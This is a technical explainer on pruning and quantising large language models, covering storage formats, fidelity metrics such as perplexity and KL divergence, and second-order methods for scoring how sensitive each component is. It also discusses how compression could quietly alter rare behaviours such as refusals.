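# Pruning and quantising large language models: measuring component damage and changes in behaviour

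## Pruning, quantisation and the parts of a language model

Pruning and quantisation are two common ways to make a trained language model smaller. Pruning deletes parts of the model or sets some of its numbers to zero. Quantisation keeps all the parts but stores their numbers less precisely, using 8, 4 or even 2 bits each instead of the original 16. The main purpose of both is to save memory. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, most of them called weights) takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is more than many laptops can spare. At 4 to 5 bits per weight, it takes up about 5 GB. It usually generates text faster too, because the computer has less data to read from memory for each word or part of a word it produces.

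A compressed model no longer computes exactly what the original did. The original model is the model before compression, and a compressed copy, or build, is one particular pruned or quantised version of it. One original can have dozens of copies, each with its own method and settings, and they may not resemble one another. Whoever makes a copy has to choose which components to remove or round most coarsely. A component is anything that can be compressed separately, from a single weight to a large slice of the network. The choice is usually based on a sensitivity score, an estimate of how much compressing one component alone degrades the model.

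### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A chatbot produces all its text this way, including refusals, so compression can change the model's behaviour only by changing these probabilities.

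Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3-8B, a widely used open model from Meta. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, which papers often call layers. A block does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that a running sum, the residual stream, travels from the bottom of the stack to the top. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outliers*, write the whole model as one sum, leaving out a final normalisation:

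$$y = \Big(X^{(0)} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\mathrm{Attn}^{(l,h)} + \sum_{l}\mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $X^{(0)}$ holds the starting vectors, the two sums are what the attention parts and the feed-forward parts of all blocks add, and the matrix $W_U$ converts the result into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

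Although the formula is a sum, removing one term can do more or less damage than the loss of that term alone, because every term depends on the stream that the earlier blocks have built up. Removing or rounding a component in block 5 changes the input of every later block. Those blocks may amplify the error or cancel it, and we can't tell which from the formula.

Each block has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and it does so in several parallel units called heads. A single head computes

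$$\mathrm{Attn}(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)X\,W_V W_O$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes ($d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head). The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In its simplest form it is $\sigma(XW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where one matrix widens the vector, a simple non-linear function $\sigma$ damps some of the entries, and a second matrix narrows the vector again. Current models add a third matrix, called the "gate". Each block therefore has seven weight matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part, and weight quantisation compresses all seven. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, reports that the three feed-forward matrices hold 80.8% of a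 block's weights in Llama-3-8B, against 66.8% in the older Llama-2-7B. Most of the memory that compression can save is therefore in the feed-forward part.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a block has many feed-forward parts, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts hold most of the model's weights, although each processes only a fraction of the tokens. This makes them attractive to compress, but their importance is hard to judge because an expert that the router rarely picks for ordinary text may matter for an unusual request.

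### Three sizes of cut

Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights with the lowest scores to zero. It is the most precise kind of pruning, but the hardest to turn into savings in memory or time. A matrix with half its entries at zero keeps its shape, so it takes less space only if the file also records where the surviving weights are. This requires one extra bit per position, so at 50% sparsity a 16-bit matrix takes 9 bits per weight and a 4-bit matrix takes 3. Most hardware also runs no faster, because it multiplies by zero as slowly as by any other number. A compromise is to zero exactly two weights in every run of four, a regular pattern that some graphics processors can use to run faster.

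Two methods for unstructured pruning are common in the literature. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of the input it multiplies, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2, and a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5. Wanda therefore deletes the 0.5 weight before the 0.1 weight, whereas a method that deletes the smallest weights would do the opposite. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to partly compensate for the deleted ones.

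Structured pruning removes whole rows or columns of a matrix, whole attention heads or whole experts. The remaining matrices are smaller but still dense, so any computer benefits from them immediately. This method is less precise, because removing a mostly dispensable head also removes any useful function it had.

Removing whole blocks is the coarsest form of pruning, and it is possible only because of the residual stream. A block adds to a vector without changing its number of entries, so one can remove the block and pass the vector straight to the next. In llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, this takes one command-line option. The documentation for its *quantize* tool includes an example that removes layers 20, 21 and 22 of a model while quantising the rest.

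### Rounding, worked through

The weights 0.12, −0.07, 0.31 and −0.40 can be quantised to four bits on a symmetric grid. Four bits can distinguish 16 codes, and the grid uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The weight with the largest magnitude has to land on the end of the grid, so the step between neighbouring grid values is 0.40 / 7 = 0.057. Quantisation divides each weight by the step and rounds the result to a whole number, which is multiplied by the step again when the model runs.

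| Weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored code | Value on use | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.10 | 2 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| −0.07 | −1.23 | −1 | −0.057 | 0.013 |
| 0.31 | 5.43 | 5 | 0.286 | 0.024 |
| −0.40 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.400 | 0 |

The rounding error is at most half a step, which is 0.029 here. An outlier makes the step larger and the other weights less precise. Adding a fifth weight of 2.0 increases the step to 2.0 / 7 = 0.286, so the first two weights round to zero and the other two to 0.286 and −0.286. Jokar measures a group's exposure to this problem by its crest factor, the largest absolute value divided by the root mean square, which the fifth weight raises from 1.5 to 2.2. Shrinking the outlier would restore the smaller step, but extreme values tend to matter for the output, so most methods keep them. Before quantising, many research methods apply a rotation or rescaling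 that spreads the outlier across its group, with a compensating change elsewhere that keeps the layer's output the same.

The cheaper defence is to keep groups small, so that an outlier spoils only its neighbours. But every group needs its own step, and the steps take up room as well. Suppose each group of 64 weights stores 4-bit codes plus two 16-bit values, a step and an offset (the offset lets the grid sit off-centre when the weights lean to one side). The cost per weight is

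$$4 + \frac{2\times 16}{64} = 4.5 \text{ bits}$$

and 8 billion parameters shrink from 16 GB to 4.5 GB. Bits per weight, counted in this way with the scaling values included, is the honest measure of size. "4-bit" is only a label, and files that carry it differ in size by 10% or more.

### What gets rounded, and when

Developers can quantise a model's weights and two things it produces as it runs, the activations and the key-value cache. Activations are the intermediate vectors that the weights multiply. Rounding them too lets the processor multiply in low precision, which helps a server that handles many users at once. The cache holds the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them. It grows with the length of the conversation and can take up more memory than the model itself. In a common shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations,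 and W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for weights, activations and cache. A test of a W4A16 build therefore covers rounded weights only and does not cover a service that also rounds the cache.

Post-training quantisation rounds the numbers in a finished model, often within minutes or hours. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the weights settle at values where rounding does little harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates quantisation-aware training highest in quality but describes it as expensive. If a developer uses this method to train a 4-bit model and publishes only that version, outsiders have no 16-bit original to compare it with.

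The simplest post-training method, round-to-nearest, is the procedure in the table above and uses only the weights. Most others also use calibration data, which is sample text run through the model to find which weights affect the output most. GPTQ rounds a matrix piece by piece and, after each piece, adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error in the matrix's output on the calibration text. AWQ identifies the input channels with large activations and scales up their weights before rounding, which reduces the relative error on those weights. It applies the inverse scaling in the preceding part of the network.

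Calibration samples are small. Where a method in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues needed calibration data, they drew 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 260,000 tokens in all. Using more text may not help much. In measurements on Llama 3 8B in the documentation of llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool, a calibrated 2-bit build did clearly better than an uncalibrated one, but a thousand tokens of calibration text gave nearly the same result as ten million. Both the calibration text and the test text came from Wikipedia, which favours the calibrated build. The sample's content is a bigger worry than its length. Encyclopaedia articles contain almost no harmful requests and no refusals, so a score computed on them gives little information about weights that matter mainly for those.

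### Formats in use

Most people who run a model at home use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. *GSQ* (2026), which proposes a better way to choose the rounded values, describes GGUF formats as widely used for local and edge deployment. A GGUF name such as Q4_K_M gives the nominal number of bits (4), the family (K) and a size variant (S, M or L). Three of these formats cover the range.

Q8_0 stores weights in groups of 32, with an 8-bit code for each weight and one 16-bit step per group, for a total of 8.5 bits per weight. Q4_K_M belongs to the newer K family. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains that this family collects weights into super-blocks of 256 and also quantises the scaling values of the smaller groups inside. According to the *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model distributed in Q4_K_M, the format uses 4 bits for most tensors and 6 for some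 key ones. Q2_K uses 2-bit codes in groups of 16.

Nominal bit widths understate the size of these files. Kurt lists Q4_K_M at roughly 4.5 bits per weight, but his file was 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit version, which is 4.89 bits per weight. llama.cpp reports the same figure for Llama-3.1-8B. The gap is wider for Q2_K, which Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, lists at 2.625 bits per weight. The finished file uses 3.16 because the default recipe stores some matrices in larger types.

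These formats were still standard in 2026. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how much quantised models differ from their originals, tested files for seven models from public repositories that generally offered the full range from Q8_0 down to Q2_K. The developer Mistral AI recommends Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and Q6_K in its documentation and describes Q8_0 as very close to lossless.

In developers' own releases, by contrast, floating-point formats have become more common. The values that a 4-bit floating-point format can represent are closer together near zero, which suits weights that cluster there. In MXFP4, 32 weights share a scale that must be a power of two, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's variant, 16 weights share a more precise scale, for a total of 4.5 bits. Jokar reviewed the major 4-bit releases of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in MXFP4.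 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking stores them in 4-bit integers, after quantisation-aware training, and a 2026 release from DeepSeek combines 4-bit floating-point experts with 8 bits for most of the rest. Alibaba's Qwen team published an AWQ build of Qwen3-32B, and NVIDIA published an NVFP4 build of Llama 3.3 70B in which the activations also have 4 bits. Both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking keep attention, the router and the input and output matrices at higher precision.

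### Working as well and behaving the same

Two numbers dominate reports of how much a copy has suffered. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The correct tokens are those in the text. The formula does not involve the original model, whose perplexity is computed separately for comparison.

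KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the two models directly. If $P(v)$ is the probability that the original gives to token $v$ at some position and $Q(v)$ is the copy's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

and the reported figure is the average over all positions. It is zero only where the two distributions are identical, and it takes in the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never appear in the text.

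A compressed copy can perform as well as the original by perplexity and still behave differently. In a toy case, the vocabulary has two tokens and the text has two positions. The original gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at both positions, so its perplexity is 2. The copy gives it 0.8 at the first position and 0.3125 at the second. The product is still 0.25, so the perplexity is still 2, but the copy's predictions differ from the original's at both positions, and the average KL divergence is 0.15.

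Real builds show a milder form of this. The figures below come from llama.cpp and are for Llama 3 8B, quantised without calibration data and tested on Wikipedia text. The bits per weight are for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. A GiB is about 1.07 GB.

| Format | Bits per weight | File (GiB) | Perplexity, copy ÷ original | Mean KL divergence | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.96 | 1.0004 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
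| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 | 1.0035 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 1.028 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.96 | 1.565 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

A 2.8% rise in perplexity is negligible for many purposes, but the Q4_K_M copy's most probable token differs from the original's at about one position in twelve. Many of these will be near-ties in which either token would do. Numerical noise also accounts for some of the disagreement, since switching between two 16-bit formats, with no compression, changed the most probable token at 0.26% of positions. The Q4_K_M copy lowered the probability of the correct token by 0.6 percentage points on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 98.7 points to a rise of 95.1.

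"Works as well" can be enough for somebody who wants a useful assistant on a laptop. Somebody who has tested the original for refusals or bias and wants those results to hold for the copy needs "behaves the same", or behavioural fidelity, including on the rare prompts that the tests covered. Fidelity doesn't measure quality, since a copy with full fidelity reproduces all of the original's mistakes, and a copy that corrected some of them would score worse on KL divergence.

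### Why one bit width wastes memory

Every format above treats some components better than others. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide puts the practical case briefly: a good mixture of types within one model achieves a much lower error for a slight increase in bits per weight. The reason is arithmetic. By the standard approximation that Kurt gives, each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter. Imagine two components of equal size, one of them sixteen times as sensitive as the other. At 4 bits each, the damage is proportional to

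$$16\times 4^{-4}+1\times 4^{-4}=0.066$$

With 5 bits for the fragile component and 3 for the robust one, the file is no larger and the damage falls to

$$16\times 4^{-5}+1\times 4^{-3}=0.031$$

which is less than half.

Below 4 bits, the choice of which blocks get more bits starts to affect test scores. Zhang and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B to an average of 3 bits by giving half of its blocks 4 bits and the other half 2, and they compared five scoring methods for choosing the halves. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 57.8%. The compressed copies scored between 38.7% and 43.2%, though they were the same size and differed only in which blocks got 4 bits. The best copy used the paper's own scoring method, so that method's lead may be overstated, and even this copy lost more than 14 points.

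The calculation with 5 and 3 bits assumed that the sensitivities of both components were known, but in practice they have to be estimated. It also added the two damages together, which assumes that neither component's error changes the effect of the other's.

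## Theory: predicting damage from small changes to the weights

The direct way to measure a component's sensitivity is to remove or round it, run the model on some text and record how much the loss rises. (The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, an average over tokens.) Testing every weight this way is infeasible for a large model, since 8 billion weights would need 8 billion runs. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) already called the method prohibitively laborious for a network with about 2,600 weights. Most sensitivity scores therefore use the slope and curvature of the loss at the original weights to estimate the effect of a small change.

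### The second-order estimate

Let $w$ be the list of all weights, $L(w)$ the loss and $d$ the change that compression makes to the weights. A Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w+d)-L(w)=g^{\top}d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd+\text{higher-order terms}$$

The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves when only weight $i$ moves, and $H_{ij}$ measures how much moving weight $i$ changes the slope with respect to weight $j$.

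Training moves the weights downhill until, ideally, no downhill direction remains. At such a minimum every slope is zero and the term $g^{\top}d$ vanishes. If $d$ is also small, the higher powers are negligible, which leaves

$$L(w+d)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd$$

The formula covers pruning and quantisation alike. Deleting weight $i$ means $d_i=-w_i$, and rounding it makes $d_i$ the rounding error.

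$H$ is hard to work with because it has a row and a column for every weight. It had 6.5 million entries for Le Cun's small network, and would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ for a model with 8 billion weights. Le Cun and colleagues kept only the diagonal, which takes about as much work to compute as the gradient. The estimated damage from deleting weight $i$ is then $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$, and the estimate for deleting several weights is the sum of their individual estimates.

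The paper tested these scores on a network that read handwritten digits from US postal codes. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores raised the loss far less than deleting the smallest weights. The predicted loss matched the measured loss until about 800 of the 2,578 weights (roughly 30%) were gone. After that, the loss rose faster than predicted. The paper attributes this to the neglected off-diagonal terms, which add up as more weights are deleted, and to the higher powers, which start to matter once larger weights are deleted. Retraining the network after pruning made it possible to delete 60% of the weights with almost no loss of performance. Most methods for large language models skip retraining because it takes too much compute, so they can't rely on it to make up for errors in their scores.

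### Letting the other weights adjust

A few years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the off-diagonal terms back. Every problem they had examined had large ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and at the same time moves all the others to where they best make up for it. To find that move, one minimises $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Hd$ subject to $d_q=-w_q$, where $q$ is the weight to delete. The solution is

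$$d=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad \Delta L=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $H^{-1}e_q$ is simply column $q$ of the inverse Hessian.

Two weights are enough for an example. Let both equal 1, and let

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the first weight and leaving the second alone means $d=(-1,0)$, so the predicted damage is $\tfrac12\times2\times1^2=1.0$. With the adjustment, the second weight moves from 1 to 2, so $d=(-1,1)$ and the predicted damage falls to 0.5.

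| Weight deleted | Cost without adjustment | Other weight moves to | Cost with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Both weights have the same magnitude, so magnitude alone gives no reason to delete one rather than the other. Based on the curvature, the predicted damage is lower for deleting the second, with or without adjustment.

In this example the diagonal alone identifies the right weight to remove, but not always. Hassibi and Stork trained nine-weight networks on the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one trained network, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Across networks trained from different starting points, only Optimal Brain Surgeon removed the right weight every time.

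### One matrix at a time

Nobody can store or invert the full Hessian of a language model. The way round this is to change the quantity that compression minimises. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, treat each weight matrix separately. For a matrix $W$ and its compressed version $\widehat W$, they minimise the output error on the calibration text,

$$\lVert WX-\widehat WX\rVert^2$$

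where each column of $X$ is the matrix's input for one calibration token. This error is already quadratic in the weights, so the second-order formula is exact. Nor does it matter whether training reached a minimum, because the error is zero at the original weights and cannot go lower. Up to a factor of 2, the Hessian is $XX^{\top}$. It depends only on the inputs, so all rows of the matrix share it, and with 4,096 inputs it has about 17 million entries.

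The $H$ in the example comes from a layer of this kind with two inputs and one output, and from two calibration tokens with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0). With both weights at 1, the outputs are 2 and 1. Deleting the first weight changes the outputs to 1 and 0, an error of 1 on each token, so half the total squared error is 1.0. Then raising the second weight to 2 restores the first token's output but leaves the second token's at 0, which reduces half the total squared error to 0.5. These are the values in the table.

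GPTQ makes the same adjustment but rounds each weight instead of setting it to zero. If rounding lowers weight $q$ by an amount $e$, the weights that are still unrounded move by $-e/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ times their entries in column $q$ of $H^{-1}$. In the example, rounding the first weight from 1 down to 0.8 moves the second from 1 up to 1.2 before the second is rounded. The rounding error of the last weight in a row can't be compensated for, because no unrounded weights remain.

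An older version of the method worked through each row separately, at each step rounding the weight that would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that any fixed order works nearly as well on large matrices, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. This cuts the computation for large matrices by a factor of thousands, and they could quantise a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor. Repeatedly updating the inverse can introduce numerical errors that ruin a matrix, so they compute the rows they need in one stable factorisation and add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$.

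Pruning makes it harder to share an inverse across rows, because each row loses different weights and would need its own. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) works through the columns from left to right and compensates for each deleted weight by adjusting only the columns to its right. All rows can then reuse the same inverses, though the compensation is slightly weaker. The method selects weights from 128 columns at a time, deleting those with the lowest $w_q^2/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$, so that columns with extreme inputs can keep more of their weights. On OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. SparseGPT reached 60% sparsity with a negligible rise in perplexity.

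The two methods solve a local problem well, but the local error counts deviations equally in every direction of a matrix's output, even though later blocks may amplify some and suppress others.

### Wanda and AWQ: scores from activations

SparseGPT has to invert $XX^{\top}$, which takes a lot of computation. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by ignoring the off-diagonal entries. $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ then reduces to $1/\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, where $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is the size of input $j$ across the calibration tokens, and SparseGPT's score becomes $w_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$. The paper's method, Wanda, uses the square root of this score, which ranks the weights in the same order.

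The squared score exactly equals the output error caused by deleting this one weight if nothing else changes. In the two-weight example, the squared scores are 2 and 1, twice the unadjusted damage in each case. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that uses a single neuron's output in place of the training loss. They report that Wanda's score can be 300 times faster to compute than SparseGPT's.

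The comparison used Meta's LLaMA models and measured average accuracy on seven tasks. In the "2:4" pattern, two of every four weights are zero.

| Method | LLaMA-7B, 50% | LLaMA-7B, 2:4 | LLaMA-2-70B, 50% | LLaMA-2-70B, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 46.9% | 44.7% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 50.6% | 67.3% | 63.9% |
| Wanda | 54.2% | 48.5% | 67.0% | 64.1% |

The original models scored 60.0% and 67.1%. Taking the inputs into account makes a large difference in every case. Adjusting the remaining weights, which only SparseGPT does, adds at most two points on the small model and almost nothing on the large one.

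Wanda deletes the same share of weights from every row. Sun and colleagues found this consistently better than deleting the lowest-scoring weights across the whole matrix, which doesn't fit the theory. If the total output error were the right thing to minimise, the extra restriction could only make the results worse. Sun and colleagues saw no such benefit in image classifiers and offer no derivation for it. The finding in language models suggests that the layer's output error is a good but imperfect proxy for damage to the model.

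Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, tested whether activations identify the important weights for quantisation. They rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits but kept 1% of the input channels at 16 bits. (A channel is one input of a matrix together with all the weights that multiply it.) The original model's perplexity was 10.86, and rounding everything raised it to 23.54. Keeping the channels with the largest activations at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39. Keeping those with the largest weights gave 22.37, hardly better than the 24.23 from a random choice.

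Storing a matrix at mixed precision slows down the hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies weights by a factor $s$ and their inputs by $1/s$. Enlarging one weight rarely makes it the largest in its group, so the rounding step usually stays the same and the error that reaches the output shrinks by a factor of about $s$. In the same model, doubling the top 1% of channels lowered the perplexity to 11.92. Multiplying them by 4 reduced their error further but gave a worse perplexity of 12.36, because in about a fifth of cases the enlarged weights increased the rounding step for the other weights in their group. AWQ therefore sets $s$ to the channel's average activation raised to a power between 0 and 1, and chooses the power by trying values and measuring the layer's output error.

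### Fisher and Hessian-trace scores

Output errors help to choose weights within one matrix, but they do not show which matrix or block needs more bits. An error in block 3 may do far more harm than an error of the same size in block 30. Comparing components across the model requires measuring their effect on its final predictions.

The Fisher information matrix provides a curvature that needs only first derivatives. Hassibi and Stork had already approximated their Hessian by averaging products of gradients, and they note that replacing squared error with KL divergence leads to the Fisher matrix. Its diagonal entry for weight $i$ is the average squared slope of the log-probability,

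$$F_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\partial w_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

and a component's score is $\tfrac12\sum_i F_{ii}d_i^2$ over the weights it contains. With the full matrix, $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Fd$ approximates the KL divergence between the original model and the compressed copy. This holds even for a model that has not reached a minimum of its loss, since the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and cannot fall below that. Strictly, the tokens $x_t$ in the average should come from the model's own predictions. A common shortcut uses the actual next tokens of the calibration text, which gives the same matrix only if the predictions match the text's statistics. How closely Fisher scores follow real damage is a matter for experiments on single components.

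A Hessian-trace score condenses a whole component into one number. If rounding errors are independent, average to zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the off-diagonal terms cancel on average and the expected damage is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd\right]=\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal. Nobody needs to compute the matrix to estimate it. For a random vector $z$ of entries 1 and −1, the average of $z^{\top}Hz$ equals the trace. In the two-weight example $z=(1,1)$ gives 5 and $z=(1,-1)$ gives 1, and their average is 3, the sum of 2 and 1.

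### The linearity theorem and bit budgets

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, turned this reasoning into a forecast for the whole model. For each layer $l$ (here a single weight matrix), let $t_l^2$ be the relative squared weight error, $\lVert\widehat W_l-W_l\rVert^2/\lVert W_l\rVert^2$. If these errors are small, the expected perplexity is

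$$\mathrm{PPL}(\widehat W)\approx\mathrm{PPL}(W)+\sum_l\alpha_l\,t_l^2$$

The constant $\alpha_l$ depends on the layer but not on the quantisation method. To measure it, they add random noise to one layer at 15 strengths, record the rise in perplexity each time and fit a line. Because the noise has no preferred direction, the result is in effect a Hessian-trace score obtained without second derivatives. To measure the constant without text, they feed the model random tokens and use KL divergence instead of perplexity.

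With the constants known, allocating bits is a budgeting problem. One measures $t_l^2$ for every layer in every available format and then picks one format per layer so that $\sum_l\alpha_l t_l^2$ is as small as possible and the total size stays within the limit. A standard solver does this in seconds. If each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter and all layers have the same size, the solution has a simple form:

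$$b_l=\bar b+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\alpha_l}{\bar\alpha}$$

Here $\bar b$ is the average number of bits and $\bar\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the constants. A layer that is four times as sensitive as another gets one more bit. For two components with sensitivities 16 and 1 and an average of 4 bits, the rule gives 5 and 3 bits, the split that halved the damage in the earlier calculation. Jokar traces this kind of allocation to the signal coding of the 1960s, which could give every coordinate its own number of bits. The dense matrix operations that run language models need all the weights in a group to have the same number of bits, so in practice the number is chosen for each whole matrix or block.

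The gain from allocating bits by layer depends on the budget. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a perplexity of 5.61 before quantisation, allocation reduced perplexity from 7.11 with equal bits to 6.39 at 3.25 bits per weight, but only from 5.91 to 5.83 at about 4.25 bits. GPTQ with equal bits reached 7.13 at the smaller size, so at that budget allocation helped more than GPTQ's more sophisticated rounding.

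The theorem requires the original weights to be at a minimum of perplexity, and perplexity to vary smoothly around them. The third and most restrictive condition is that, after each layer is rescaled by its size, the curvature is about equal in every direction within a layer and the layers do not interact. Hassibi and Stork had shown that the full Hessian of a small network is far from meeting this condition. But Malinovskii and colleagues rotate the weights at random before rounding, which scatters the errors over many directions, so mainly the average curvature matters. Their forecasts for Llama 3.1 8B agreed well with measured perplexity above about 3 bits per weight and diverged from it below that. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which half of the blocks had only 2 bits, is therefore outside the range where the evidence supports the formula.

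According to the paper, the theorem also does not directly apply to the error that GPTQ minimises. The theorem's forecast depends on how far the weights move, whereas GPTQ moves them further to keep the output closer to the original. In the two-weight example, deleting the first weight changes the weights by a squared distance of 1 if the second is left alone and 2 if it is adjusted. A forecast based on weight error would therefore double with adjustment, while the actual damage falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Layer constants measured with random noise may still help to rank layers for a GPTQ build, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

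Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BARQ*, prove a more cautious result for errors weighted by curvature from calibration data. Their proof includes the gap between half the weighted error and the rise in loss as a separate quantity, rather than assuming it is zero. A better fit to the weights is then certain to lower the loss only if the weighted error falls by more than twice the sum of the gaps before and after. The theorem doesn't bound those gaps in advance for any particular model, so a user still has to measure the loss.

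### Where the assumptions fail

Rounding to 8 bits changes most weights very little, but pruning changes a weight by its full value, and rounding to 2 bits can change it by nearly as much. The limits reported for the digit network (30% of weights) and Llama 3.1 8B (3 bits) indicate where changes become too large for the theory, but they are specific to those networks and the methods used.

A language model is also unlikely to sit exactly at a minimum. Developers stop training when the budget runs out, then often train the model further on conversations, so the loss on an encyclopaedia sample is not what they minimised last. A leftover slope matters most for small changes. With a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, moving a weight by 0.01 changes the loss by 0.001 through the slope and by only 0.0001 through the curvature. *Wanda++* (2025) cites work by Das and colleagues that improved on Wanda's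 score by adding the gradient, which suggests that the slope is useful in practice. The first-order effects of random rounding errors cancel on average, and Malinovskii and colleagues drop the condition for quantisers whose errors average to zero. Pruning always pushes weights towards zero, so its first-order effects don't cancel in this way.

Even two weights can interact. Deleting one without adjusting the other causes damage of 1.0 or 0.5, depending on which is deleted, but deleting both causes damage of 2.5, more than the sum of 1.5. Some methods account for part of this interaction. Wanda, for example, prunes the layers in order and scores each one using inputs from the layers already pruned. Experiments on whole models show how far the total damage in real networks differs from the sum of the individual damages.

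All the data-based scores also rely on calibration text that resembles the text the model will process later. Lin and colleagues quantised OPT-6.7B to 3 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, calibrating on either medical abstracts or company emails, and tested each copy on both. Calibrating on the kind that did not match the test text raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points with GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ. The test comes from AWQ's own developers, but the difference is consistent with the theory, because GPTQ tunes individual weights to the calibration inputs, while AWQ takes only average activation sizes and one power per layer from them. Suppose the small layer from the example later receives a third token with inputs (0, 1), for which its original output is 1. Deleting the first weight leaves this output unchanged, but the adjustment that halved the error on the two calibration tokens raises it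 to 2.

Even an accurate forecast of the loss may be a poor guide to behaviour. When Le Cun and colleagues cut a whole layer from an earlier digit-recognition network, the squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by half on new data, yet the network misclassified fewer new digits than before. With refusals, the concern is that behaviour could change while the average loss barely moves. Suppose that one position in 100,000 of the calibration text is the start of a refusal, and compression lowers the probability of the correct token there from 0.9 to 0.006. The loss at that position rises by 5, but the average loss rises by only 0.00005 and perplexity by 0.005%, about an eighth of the rise that llama.cpp measured for the nearly lossless Q8_0 format. A sample of 260,000 tokens would contain two or three such positions. The Hessian is averaged over the same tokens, so these positions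 have little effect on it either. In the extreme case, where the input to a weight needed only for refusals is zero throughout the sample, Wanda gives the weight a score of zero and deletes it first.

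## Experiments that remove or round one component at a time

A model with 8 billion weights has too many to test one by one, but it has only about 32 blocks and 224 weight matrices inside them, so researchers can directly measure the damage from removing or rounding each of these larger components. They run the original model on a fixed set of texts or questions and record how well it does. Then they delete or round one component, run the same set again and record the change. They restore that component before testing the next.

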